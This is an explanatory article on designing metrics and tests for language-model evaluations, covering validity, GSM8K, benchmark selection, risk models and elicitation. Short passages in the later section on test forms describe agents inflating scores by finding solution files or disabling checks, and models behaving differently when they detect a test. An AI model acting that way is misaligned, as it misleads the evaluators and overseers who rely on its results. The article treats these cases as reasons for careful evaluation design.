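# Metric design for evaluating language models

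## What an evaluation of a language model measures

An evaluation of a language model is a structured test of what the model can do or how it tends to behave. A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and produces text in reply to a written request (the prompt). The evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, scores the replies, and uses the scores to support a claim about the model, such as that it can do school mathematics. The test is often a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks (items) with a rule for scoring them. Developers run evaluations to compare successive versions of a model, and buyers use the results to choose between products. Some laws now refer to evaluations too. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, as *Measurement to Meaning*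 (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Most of what people want to know about a model cannot be observed directly. Reasoning and honesty, for example, are constructs, which are abilities or properties that an evaluation is meant to measure. Evaluators can only infer them from a model's answers to particular questions. Psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to test intelligence and personality, and much of the vocabulary of model evaluation comes from them.

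Government institutes, nonprofits, companies and academic groups all evaluate models, and any of them can be called a testing body. The companies include model developers and the businesses that deploy their models. Draft guidance on automated benchmarks from NIST, the US standards agency, is for both of these groups and for outside evaluators. Nine countries and the European Union work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for third-party evaluators.

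### The chain from construct to claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes an evaluation as a chain of steps. The evaluator starts from a construct (the paper's term is "phenomenon"), chooses a task to represent it, applies a metric that turns the responses into a number, and uses that number to support a claim about the construct. The paper's worked example is GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

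Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, explain how they built it. Human writers composed about 8,500 problems, of which roughly 1,000 serve as the test. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. In a typical item, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model has to work out how many each person gets. (Four times 24 is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.)

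The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to answer word problems. The metric is exact match, which gives a reply one point if its final number equals the reference answer and zero otherwise. The claim is about reasoning, since Cobbe and colleagues offered the problems as a way of probing the "informal reasoning ability" of language models. A model that scores 95% has matched the reference answer on about 950 of 1,000 problems. This score supports the claim that the model can reason only if the problems test reasoning and exact match scores the answers correctly.

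### Where each link can fail

An evaluation can go wrong before anyone writes a test item. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the loose everyday idea of something like reasoning from an explicit definition of it, and observes that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the loose idea to the measuring instrument. GSM8K is fairly good in this respect, because Cobbe and colleagues said that its difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension and partly from logical reasoning. But a wrong answer to the cookie problem looks the same whether the model misread the question, lost track of a step or multiplied badly. Cobbe and colleagues gave their own model a calculator so that errors in arithmetic would not affect its answers. Bean and colleagues prefer to have the scoring program do the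 arithmetic, so that differences in test set-up do not affect the scores.

A task measures its construct poorly when its items are faulty. One of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print has the wrong answer. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six; three people have 3 sodas each, two have 4 and one has 5. That makes 22 sodas out of 36, so 14 are left, but the reference solution adds an extra 3 and arrives at 11. Exact-match scoring therefore marks the correct answer wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of the problems had serious errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, estimated about 5%; in one faulty item, ten cattle stalls become twenty halfway through. Faulty items can also hide models' real mistakes. By the time of that study, leading models scored around 95%, and people commonly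 blamed the remaining errors on the questions. When Vendrow and colleagues corrected or removed the bad items in GSM8K and fourteen other benchmarks, they found that on most of the cleaned sets, no model of early 2025 got everything right.

Even a sound test item can give a misleading result if the item or a close copy was in the model's training data. This is called contamination, and it lets a model recall an answer it could not have worked out. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect using 1,205 newly commissioned problems in the style of GSM8K. People solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones, so the new set was no harder. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the most advanced models showed almost no drop. Phi-2, a small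 model that lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems. Memorization had therefore inflated some scores, but it did not account for most of the models' performance.

Exact match is simple to apply but can score answers wrongly. The scoring program that Zhang and colleagues used takes the last number in a reply as the answer, so a model that states the right result and then adds a remark containing another number gets no credit. When they had people extract the badly formatted answers by hand for some of the models, their findings barely changed. As Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge, a model may also reach the right number through flawed reasoning. Exact match gives it full marks, and this error is harder to catch. It hardly matters to someone who only wants correct answers, but it matters a good deal when the score is used to support a claim about reasoning.

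The claim drawn from an evaluation is the part people stretch most freely. Salaudeen and colleagues consider a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and compare two claims about it. The claim that it will also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook goes only a little beyond the evidence, and anyone can check it by giving the model those questions. The claim that it has reached expert human reasoning in mathematics goes much further, because reasoning is a construct and olympiad problems test only part of it. The further a claim goes beyond what the evaluator measured, the more evidence it needs. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for the NIST centre that tests AI models, Keller, Steed and Bergman say that accuracy on maths problems is frequently presented as "mathematical reasoning". Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K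 generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but ask for more clarity when its results are interpreted as evidence of logical reasoning.

Low scores can also lead researchers to conclude too much. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made new versions of 100 GSM8K problems by changing names and numbers. Accuracy fell across 25 models, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of those significant changes.

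Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that adding a supposedly irrelevant clause to each problem cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2026 repeat of this experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models. Accuracy again fell sharply at first. The experimenters then discarded every clause that a sensible reader might think relevant, such as a note that officials had later counted three of a player's baskets as two-pointers. On the remaining 117 of the 945 clauses, no model's accuracy fell by more than about 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no fall. This was not an exact replication, since Apple had not released the original clauses and a language model wrote the new ones. Even so, the result leaves little support for the argument that the drop exposed an inability to reason. But it does not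 show that the models can reason in general, because the problems are still grade-school arithmetic.

### Dimension, metric and approach

Any score depends on the evaluator's choice of dimension, metric, and approach, which people often confuse. A dimension is one construct that the evaluator chooses to measure and report separately. The metric is the rule that turns responses into a reported number. The approach is how the evaluator obtains the responses, including the wording of the prompt, any worked examples or tools, and the permitted length of a reply. "Accuracy", for example, is a metric that people often list as a dimension without specifying what the model is accurate about.

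Inspect, software that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes for running evaluations, builds each evaluation from three separate parts. According to UK AISI's *Tutorial*, these are a dataset of samples, a "solver" that produces an answer to each sample, and a "scorer" that grades the answers. An evaluator can replace the solver without changing the dataset or the scorer.

Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers can change its result a great deal. Cobbe and colleagues trained a fairly small model to write out its working before giving an answer, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained it to give the answer directly, it solved 5.2%. The problems and the metric were the same both times, but the training also differed, which may have affected the scores. In a cleaner case, Zhang and colleagues found that their software's default limit of 256 tokens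 (words or pieces of words) per reply cut some models off in the middle of their reasoning, so they raised the limit to 1,000.

For this reason, NAAIMES treats scoring answers differently from producing them. Evaluators should always apply the same scoring criteria and graders to every model. They may vary prompts and settings if the aim is elicitation, which means adjusting these so that the test shows the best each model can do.

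### An invented case: the benefits office

Suppose a public benefits office wants a language model to answer citizens' written questions about who qualifies for a payment, how much it is and when to apply. The office is choosing between two models, A and B. The office, the models and all figures about them are invented.

Staff pick 200 questions from past correspondence and write a reference answer to each. They give both models the same instructions and the office's published guidance, and ask each model every question once. Model A gives 170 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. Model B gives 160 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. On the other 30 questions, Model B abstains, meaning it declines to answer because it is unsure, and refers the citizen to a caseworker.

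| | GSM8K | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Multi-step mathematical reasoning | Giving citizens correct information about benefits |
| Task | About 1,000 grade-school word problems | 200 questions from past correspondence |
| Approach | Usually a prompt with a few solved examples | Same instructions and guidance for both models, one reply per question |
| Metric | Percentage of final numbers that match the reference | Percentage of replies that agree with the staff's reference answer |
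| Claim | The model can reason through several steps | Model A is the better choice for the office |

A gives more correct answers than B (85% against 80%), but also more wrong answers (15% against 5%). Which one ranks higher on the same replies therefore depends on the metric. The right metric for the office depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a referral. A wrong answer about a deadline may lose someone a payment, while a referral takes up a caseworker's time.

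### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct the test is meant to measure. It belongs more to a particular use of a score than to the test itself, a view that Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adopts from educational testing. For example, the office's 200 questions could be good evidence about written enquiries but poor evidence about telephone calls. Bean and colleagues treat the kinds of validity below as aspects of construct validity, whereas Salaudeen and colleagues treat content, predictive and external validity as separate from it.

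Reliability is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same on repetition. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared their rankings of models with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmarking study. On ten shared benchmarks the rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). On four others, which required free-text answers in an exact form, the average was only 0.25, probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples and Desai and colleagues had not. Only three models appeared in both studies, so these numbers are rough. A reliable benchmark can still miss much of its construct (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

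Content validity is the degree to which the items cover the whole construct, including the parts that are awkward to test. GSM8K contains only problems with answers, so it doesn't measure how a model handles a problem without one. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports an experiment that altered 100 GSM8K problems in graded steps. The stronger models coped with most of the rewording, but performance collapsed on questions with an impossible premise. This matters to the benefits office because citizens will ask about payments that do not exist.

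Convergent validity is the degree to which a test's scores agree with scores on other tests of the same construct. When Desai and colleagues ranked 53 models on a large collection of benchmarks, tests of reasoning put the models in similar orders, but tests of refusal, the readiness to turn down harmful requests, often did not. They caution that refusal may have several parts, in which case even good tests of it could disagree.

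Discriminant validity is the degree to which a test's scores are distinct from scores on tests of other constructs. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other tests of bias.

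Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast a later outcome. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) emphasizes one outcome most, performance in deployment. If the office's metric has predictive validity, the model with the better score will send fewer letters that caseworkers have to correct. The office can test this by running both models for a month and counting the corrected letters from each.

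External validity is the degree to which a result under test conditions holds in real use. Evidence of it is often missing when a product goes on sale. Reynolds gives the example of legal research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations, or invented content, because of their design; a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Reynolds also warns against filling such a gap by combining studies that leave a step between them untested. Suppose the benefits office shows that A answers 85% of its test questions correctly, and a neighbouring office shows that its caseworkers catch most of the errors in drafts from a different model. Even if both findings are sound, they do not show that letters drafted by A will be correct when they are sent, because nobody has tested whether caseworkers notice the kind of mistake A makes.

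## Choosing the dimensions

The benefits office compared its two models on correct, wrong and missing answers because these were easy to count. Whether they are the right things to count depends on what the office needs from a model, and an evaluator should settle that before writing or choosing any items. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, came to the same view after testing language models that recommended houses to prospective buyers. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA and 17 other organisations conclude that the highest-stakes decisions are about what to measure and why. Even a well-executed evaluation can miss the most serious harms if nobody chose to measure them.

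### From a decision to a benchmark

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a first draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have revised the draft since. NAAIMES still cited the initial version in July, and NIST's list of updates in early December showed no later version, although that list is incomplete and omits the January draft too.

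The guide NAAIMES published in July builds on the NIST draft. Several of the guide's recommendations come almost word for word from the checklist in the review by Bean and colleagues, so the guide and the review should not count as independent support for the same advice. The procedure below mostly follows the guide.

Before developing or running any test, the evaluator writes down the decision that the result will inform. For example, a company that uses a model to sift job applications should measure recall, the share of strong candidates that the model picks out, if it worries about missing strong candidates. If it worries about interviewing weak ones, it should measure precision, the share of the model's picks who are strong. The decision also affects how good a score has to be. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an AI agent (a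 model that takes actions by itself) with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but inadequate for working alone.

The next step is to define the construct operationally, in terms of something a tester can observe. "Scientific ability" is too vague. "The ability to answer graduate-level science questions", an example from NAAIMES, is much closer to an operational definition. When people disagree about what a word means, Bean and colleagues suggest stating what does not count, for instance that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

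Evaluators should define the construct before testing, because otherwise the results could shape the definition. In the ARIA 0.1 pilot, a trial of methods for assessing AI applications, NIST matched the test items to a construct only after the tests, and noted that future rounds could do this at the design stage.

The evaluator then lists what the definition leaves out. For example, a test of single replies to customers excludes long conversations, and readers who know this will not take the score as evidence of how the model handles long conversations.

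Many constructs have several parts, which the evaluator should measure separately. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that treats "agentic capabilities" as including recognising what a user intends and producing output in a set structure. A single score cannot show which part a model failed. A test can also measure skills outside the construct. A test of medical knowledge that requires answers in a strict computer format also tests formatting, and 21.1% of the benchmarks in their review require such formats. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill on its own and allowing retries. They accept a combined score when no single measure of a concept is adequate. Whether two parts are distinct is partly a statistical question, since models that do well on one may nearly always do well on the other.

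Only now does the evaluator look for benchmarks. NAAIMES recommends surveying the public ones, many of which come ready to run in software such as Inspect, and recording how each relates to the construct:

- A benchmark may measure the construct directly, as a set of real benefits questions measures the ability to answer benefits questions. The evaluator should check that the items cover the range of relevant tasks and resemble real use in their format.
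- It may be conceptually related to the evaluator's objective, as a general reading test is to answering benefits questions. The evaluator then needs evidence for the connection, which may come from use cases, expert knowledge or an analysis of possible threats.
- It may predict a later outcome, such as the number of corrected letters, even if its items look nothing like the work. The evaluator then needs evidence of predictive validity.

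A benchmark can pass this check and still be a poor choice. If it is far too easy or too hard, it will not separate the models. Saturation, when leading models all score near the top, is a particular concern when comparing the most capable ones. NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators read some of the items and consider how varied and numerous they are. Contamination is less likely if the questions or answers have stayed private. Practical considerations include cost, whether the benchmark works with different AI systems, and whether there are published results to check against.

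### What published benchmarks do

The review by Bean and colleagues is the best available evidence on how often benchmark designers take these steps. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed them to 522. On a sample of 50 articles that people had also labelled, the model scored 84% on a measure that penalises both wrongly kept and wrongly rejected articles. Finally, 29 expert reviewers read these 522 articles and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

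Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the construct they set out to measure, but reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the construct, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So about two benchmarks in five had a definition that most people in the field would accept. Some important constructs have no agreed meaning, so a contested definition is not necessarily a bad one, but it does mean that two benchmarks with the same word in their titles may measure different things.

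Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity. The standard for evidence was loose enough to include articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. About a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others for similar constructs, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

The percentages are approximate. Most articles had one main reviewer, and when two people independently reviewed 46 of them, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, so its findings apply to academic practice and may not hold for commercial or government testing.

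### Three places to find dimensions

Even a careful procedure doesn't determine where the candidate dimensions come from. An evaluator can take them from an existing catalogue, derive them from an account of how harm might occur, or ask the people who will use the model or be affected by its results.

The best-known catalogue is HELM, which researchers at Stanford University published in 2022. They took 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news, and applied seven measures to each as far as possible. These were:

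- accuracy
- calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right)
- robustness to small changes in the input
- fairness across groups of people
- bias in the text it generates
- toxicity
- efficiency

The Stanford team called all seven "metrics", though most are dimensions that each need their own metric. The team measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and metric.

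A catalogue makes results comparable. Before HELM, the average model had results on only about 18% of the core scenarios, and developers could choose the tests that suited them. HELM raised the figure to 96% across 30 models. A catalogue also shows what has not been tested and prompts evaluators to examine properties they would not have thought of. However, it is not designed for the decision at hand, so some of its scores, such as one for summarising news, are of little use to the benefits office.

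Catalogues of dimensions also change over time. HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard the Stanford team launched in March 2025, has one benchmark for each of five abilities: general knowledge, reasoning, following instructions, dialogue and mathematics. The team reports safety separately. The leaderboard is easier to read than the 2022 grid, but it doesn't show calibration and robustness beside accuracy for every scenario.

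The Princeton researchers propose a smaller set of four dimensions, for reliability alone, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The dimensions are consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether a model can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety, which includes how much damage a failure does. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while their overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. They call the findings preliminary, and the models are no longer current, but their reason for separating the dimensions does not depend on the trend. If two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks but only one always fails on the same tasks, its owner can avoid giving it those tasks, which is not possible with an agent that fails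 on different tasks each time.

A risk model traces a possible harm back to the capabilities that would make it more likely. For a cyberattack, it would set out who might attack, which steps they can already carry out, where they get stuck, and whether a language model could get them past that point. The dimensions to measure are the capabilities that would help attackers past the points where they get stuck. A model could score high on a test of general programming skill without the score having much to do with the danger. NIST's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, has one appendix on chemical and biological misuse, another on cyber misuse, and another on the characteristics of measurement tasks.

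Risk models often lead to questions that a benchmark cannot answer. A model that can explain a dangerous procedure adds to the risk only if people can do more with it than they could with a search engine. Uplift studies measure that difference by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. NIST opened a draft on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on 24 November 2026. SI is short for super intelligence.

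The third source is the needs of users and affected people. NAAIMES refers readers to Singapore's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* for more on business and policy objectives. The kit is for testing finished applications, where the same model may need different tests for different uses. Its 2025 consultation draft concentrated on four risks common to such applications: invented content, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts.

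NIST goes further in this direction in AI 200-2, an August 2026 draft it announced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organisation states its own objectives and builds an assessment around them, choosing "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts it cares about. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. The framework has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. The dimensions therefore fit the decision closely, but one organisation's results are hard to compare with another's.

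An organisation's objectives may also differ from the interests of the people it serves. The owner of a housing website could be satisfied with a model that recommends houses quickly and describes them accurately, even if it steers buyers of different races towards different neighbourhoods. NFHA argues that existing benchmarks miss such discrimination because the field has not turned these concerns into criteria, not because any particular benchmark is badly made. In high-stakes uses, it wants evaluators to test for disparate treatment (different outputs for identical inputs depending on a person's protected group) and disparate impact (worse outcomes for one group). It also wants legal and compliance staff to help set the objectives. The letter contains no figures from NFHA's housing test, so it cannot show how common the problem is, but it does show a kind of harm that an evaluator could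 easily overlook by consulting only the website's owner.

### Should a risk model be compulsory?

Published guidance differs on how strongly it calls for risk modelling. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commits developers who sign it to modelling each systemic risk they identify, in addition to running evaluations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, similarly urged NIST in its *Response to NIST RFI* (2024) to highlight threat modelling as "an essential activity" that should inform new evaluations of powerful models. NAAIMES mentions threat models only as one way to support the use of a benchmark that does not measure the construct directly. NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework leaves organisations to develop assessments from their own objectives.

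The case for requiring an explanation of how a capability leads to harm is that, without one, a capability score is meaningless as a measure of danger. An evaluator cannot tell, for example, whether 60% on a cybersecurity benchmark is alarming or trivial. Writing the explanation down also lets others criticize its assumptions, and it helps evaluators with little money decide what to test first.

However, a risk model is a set of guesses about people's intentions and skills, and a detailed one can make those guesses seem more reliable than they are. Evaluators who must follow it may also stop looking for harms that its writers did not imagine. Marks, who has spent much of his career on technology risk assessments, warns that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He is writing about evaluation frameworks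 in general, but a compulsory risk model could easily lead to the same problem.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating all evaluations alike. If a developer claims that its model is safe to release because it scored low on a test of dangerous capability, that claim already depends on a risk model, and the developer should have to state that risk model. A company choosing between two translation tools makes no such claim and may need only a short list of ways a bad translation could hurt someone. NFHA's proposal would require discrimination tests in fields that civil rights law governs, whatever risks the evaluator identifies. That protects people from harms that an evaluator has failed to imagine or doesn't want to find, which a rule requiring evaluators to write their own risk models would not do.

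### The pull of automatic grading

Automatic grading can unintentionally narrow the list of dimensions. A program can easily check a reply against a reference when the question has one short right answer, so evaluators write questions of that kind. They drop properties that call for judgement, such as whether a worried applicant would understand an explanation, or replace them with a proxy such as sentence length. NAAIMES describes this as a selection pressure towards constructs that machines can readily score.

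The figures from Bean and colleagues are consistent with pressure to choose constructs that can be scored automatically. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 81.3% used exact match, 40.7% used it as the only metric, and 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These figures do not prove that automation drove the choice of construct, because reusing old data also saves work, and 42.6% of the benchmarks drew on existing ones.

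NAAIMES advises evaluators to treat automation as a separate design decision and to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. NFHA found such checks essential because people who reviewed the raw data from its housing test found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. But checking the grading cannot reveal that a dimension was left out of the test, so it is safer to choose the dimensions first and then decide which ones a machine can grade. A language model working from a rubric (a written list of criteria) can now grade many open-ended answers, which makes it easier to keep dimensions that need such answers.

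### The benefits office draws up its list

The office must decide which of the two models, if either, should reply to citizens' letters without a caseworker reading each reply first. Staff begin with a simple risk model, in which a wrong deadline can cause missed payments and a wrong amount can lead a family to spend money it will not receive. They then ask caseworkers and local advice groups what goes wrong now. The advice groups say that people who write in a minority language often get worse answers, and that two people with the same question sometimes get different answers.

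From this the office arrives at four scored dimensions and one condition that a model either meets or fails.

| | What the office measures | Where the idea came from | How the test relates to the construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Agreement with the staff's reference answer on eligibility, amounts and dates | Risk model | Direct |
| Abstention when unsure | Referral to a caseworker when the guidance does not settle the question, and an answer when it does | Risk model and caseworkers | Direct |
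| Consistency | The same advice when the question comes again, in the same or different words | Advice groups | Direct |
| Language coverage | Correctness in each language that citizens commonly use | Advice groups | Direct for real letters, related for translated ones |
| Protection of personal data (pass or fail) | No disclosure of one citizen's details to another | Risk model | Related, since staff stage the attempts |

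Staff report the three sub-components of correctness separately because an error about a deadline is harder to repair than one about an amount. Consistency has two sub-components, one for repeated questions and one for reworded questions. The Princeton researchers would count the first under consistency and the second under robustness. The office keeps both under one heading because citizens experience them as the same problem, but it records the results separately. It also reads the consistency results alongside correctness, since a model can be perfectly consistent by always giving the same wrong date.

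Abstention is the hardest dimension to define. The first trial counted Model B's referrals but did not show whether they were sensible. A model that referred every letter would never give a wrong answer, but it would be useless. Staff therefore need to mark in advance which questions a caseworker should handle, and to add some that the published guidance cannot settle. The first trial also could not measure consistency, because each model was given each question only once.

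Personal data is different because the office would not accept a disclosure, however many answers the model got right. If the office scored data protection like the other dimensions and averaged them, a model that leaked a claimant's address could still outscore one that didn't. A pass-or-fail condition prevents this. The Princeton researchers similarly recommend that evaluators specify limits that a system must not break and record how serious each violation is.

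The office rejected "reasoning ability" as a dimension. The company that sells Model A quotes a high score on a public mathematics benchmark, and some staff wanted to include the score because many benefit calculations take several steps. But the correctness test already contains real questions that need such calculations, while the benchmark is only related to the office's work. Adding the score would count the same ability twice, and the benchmark is weaker evidence of it. The office might have decided differently if it had no past letters to use.

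Its list of exclusions includes telephone calls, tone and whether a model treats people differently by name or apparent ethnicity. Staff left out the last item because the model only explains published rules and does not decide claims. NFHA would probably object, since it lists benefits agencies among the places where governments already use AI and poor evaluation can hurt people. The objection is a good one because a model that gives some applicants fuller explanations than others could affect who goes on to claim. Because the exclusion is in writing, an advice group can challenge it before the office chooses a model.

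## Choosing the form of the test

Several forms of test can produce evidence about a chosen dimension, but they support different claims. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) compares three evaluations of whether AI could contribute to a biological attack. OpenAI and the think tank RAND each ran an uplift study, comparing people who had only the internet with people who also had a model. Google DeepMind's evaluators worked with experts to write hostile prompts and see how often the model gave a problematic reply. A model could give many problematic replies to such prompts and still add little to what people can do.

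Dow and colleagues break the design of an evaluation into seven choices: the setting, the type of task, who or what supplies the inputs, whether the exchange has one turn or many, how long it lasts, the type of metric and the method of scoring. They call these choices "dimensions", though none of them is a construct to measure. Some combinations are common enough to have names.

### Nine common forms

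Costs rise roughly from the top of this table to the bottom.

| Form | Claim it can support | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The model can pick the right answer from a list | Very little, since a program scores every reply | Whether the model could produce the answer without the list |
| Open answer | The model can produce a correct or useful answer | Little to run, more to grade | Long exchanges, and anything the model does besides answering |
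| Test of propensity | The model tends to behave in a certain way in the situations tested | Many runs in varied situations | Situations that nobody thought to include |
| Agent task | The model can complete a job of several steps with the tools provided | A secure test environment and more computing | Obstacles and people outside that environment |
| Adversarial testing | Someone can make the system fail in a particular way | Skilled testers, or a great many of them | How often ordinary users would meet the failure |
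| Expert assessment | The work meets a professional standard | Specialists' time for every reply | Whether a non-specialist could make use of the work |
| Open-world task | An agent can do a long, real job at least once | Up to tens of thousands of dollars, plus close reading of the logs | The usual success rate |
| Controlled trial with people | Access to the model changes how well people perform | Months of work and many participants | Newer models and other kinds of user |
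| Field study | The system works for its users in its normal setting | Time, staff and some risk to users | Rare failures, and often the cause of common ones |

Multiple choice is fast and easy to scale because correctness is simple to compute, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out. But the list of options gives the model help it won't have in real use. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that always guesses, which raises its accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions but would make it worse at supporting a doctor's decisions.

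An open answer removes that help and is harder to grade. The grading method can even change the form of a test. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for experts to grade by hand, but its results commonly come from a version graded by a language model. Kapoor and colleagues consider that version much closer to an ordinary automated benchmark.

An agent's score on a task can be too high or too low. It may be too high because the agent took a shortcut, such as finding a solution file left in the test environment or disabling a check that it would fail. NAAIMES recommends isolating the environment carefully and searching the logs for cheating. The score may be too low because the agent was stopped by an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a usage limit or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block bots). The final result alone is not enough to identify either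 problem. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) argues that evaluators should judge the whole sequence of actions, including whether the agent can recover from a mistake.

Most of these forms can measure capability, which is what a model can do, but a test of propensity measures what it tends to do. A model may be able to refer a doubtful case to a caseworker and still guess most of the time. Propensity is harder to test because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, because success proves a capability whether or not the agent has been told. This reasoning does not extend to good behaviour, because a model might behave well only when a task looks like a test.

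Adversarial testing can prove that a failure is possible but not that it is impossible, because unsuccessful attacks show only that these testers, with their skills and time, did not find a way in. The choice of testers therefore matters. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports the criticism that developers' own teams lack diversity and favour their employers' categories of harm over those that users would choose. It also describes public exercises meant to correct this, including one in Singapore that tested for bias in nine countries and languages and produced data for building benchmarks.

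NIST says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short. NAAIMES suggests combining forms in layers, with automated tests as a baseline or a first screen. An evaluator with ten candidate models might use an automated test to reject seven and have experts evaluate the other three. This works only if the automated test measures something relevant. Otherwise, it may reject the best model.

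### Best-case and typical performance

An evaluator also has to decide whether to measure the best a model can do or what it usually does. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know the most a model can do, because attackers will keep trying until something works. A company that wants to automate its invoices needs to know how often the system will get an ordinary invoice right.

Measuring the best case requires elicitation. The evaluator might reword an ambiguous instruction, switch to a format the model handles better, or raise the reasoning effort, which is how much text the model may generate while working towards an answer. Without such adjustments, a low score may reflect a poor set-up rather than a lack of ability.

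Giving every model an identical prompt can be unfair. If the evaluator developed the prompt while working with one model, the others are tested with a prompt tuned for that model. An identical prompt is right for measuring how models respond to that particular prompt, for instance because a product's instructions are already fixed. To measure what each model can do, it is fairer to spend the same effort on finding a good prompt for each.

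Elicitation can also go too far. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score is partly reporting luck. NAAIMES recommends dividing the items into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for improving prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically the other 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is finished

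The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark can use a much smaller share for tuning. NAAIMES lists tuning on the same items that produce the final score as one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. Measuring typical performance also takes a careful set-up, but the aim there is to match the prompts and settings that people will use.

Open-world evaluations are an extreme form of best-case test. Kapoor and colleagues use the term for long, messy, real-world tasks that evaluators run only a few times and assess mainly by studying what the agent did. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test. For example, the researchers asked an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes,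 and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent could not find login details that the researchers had already provided.

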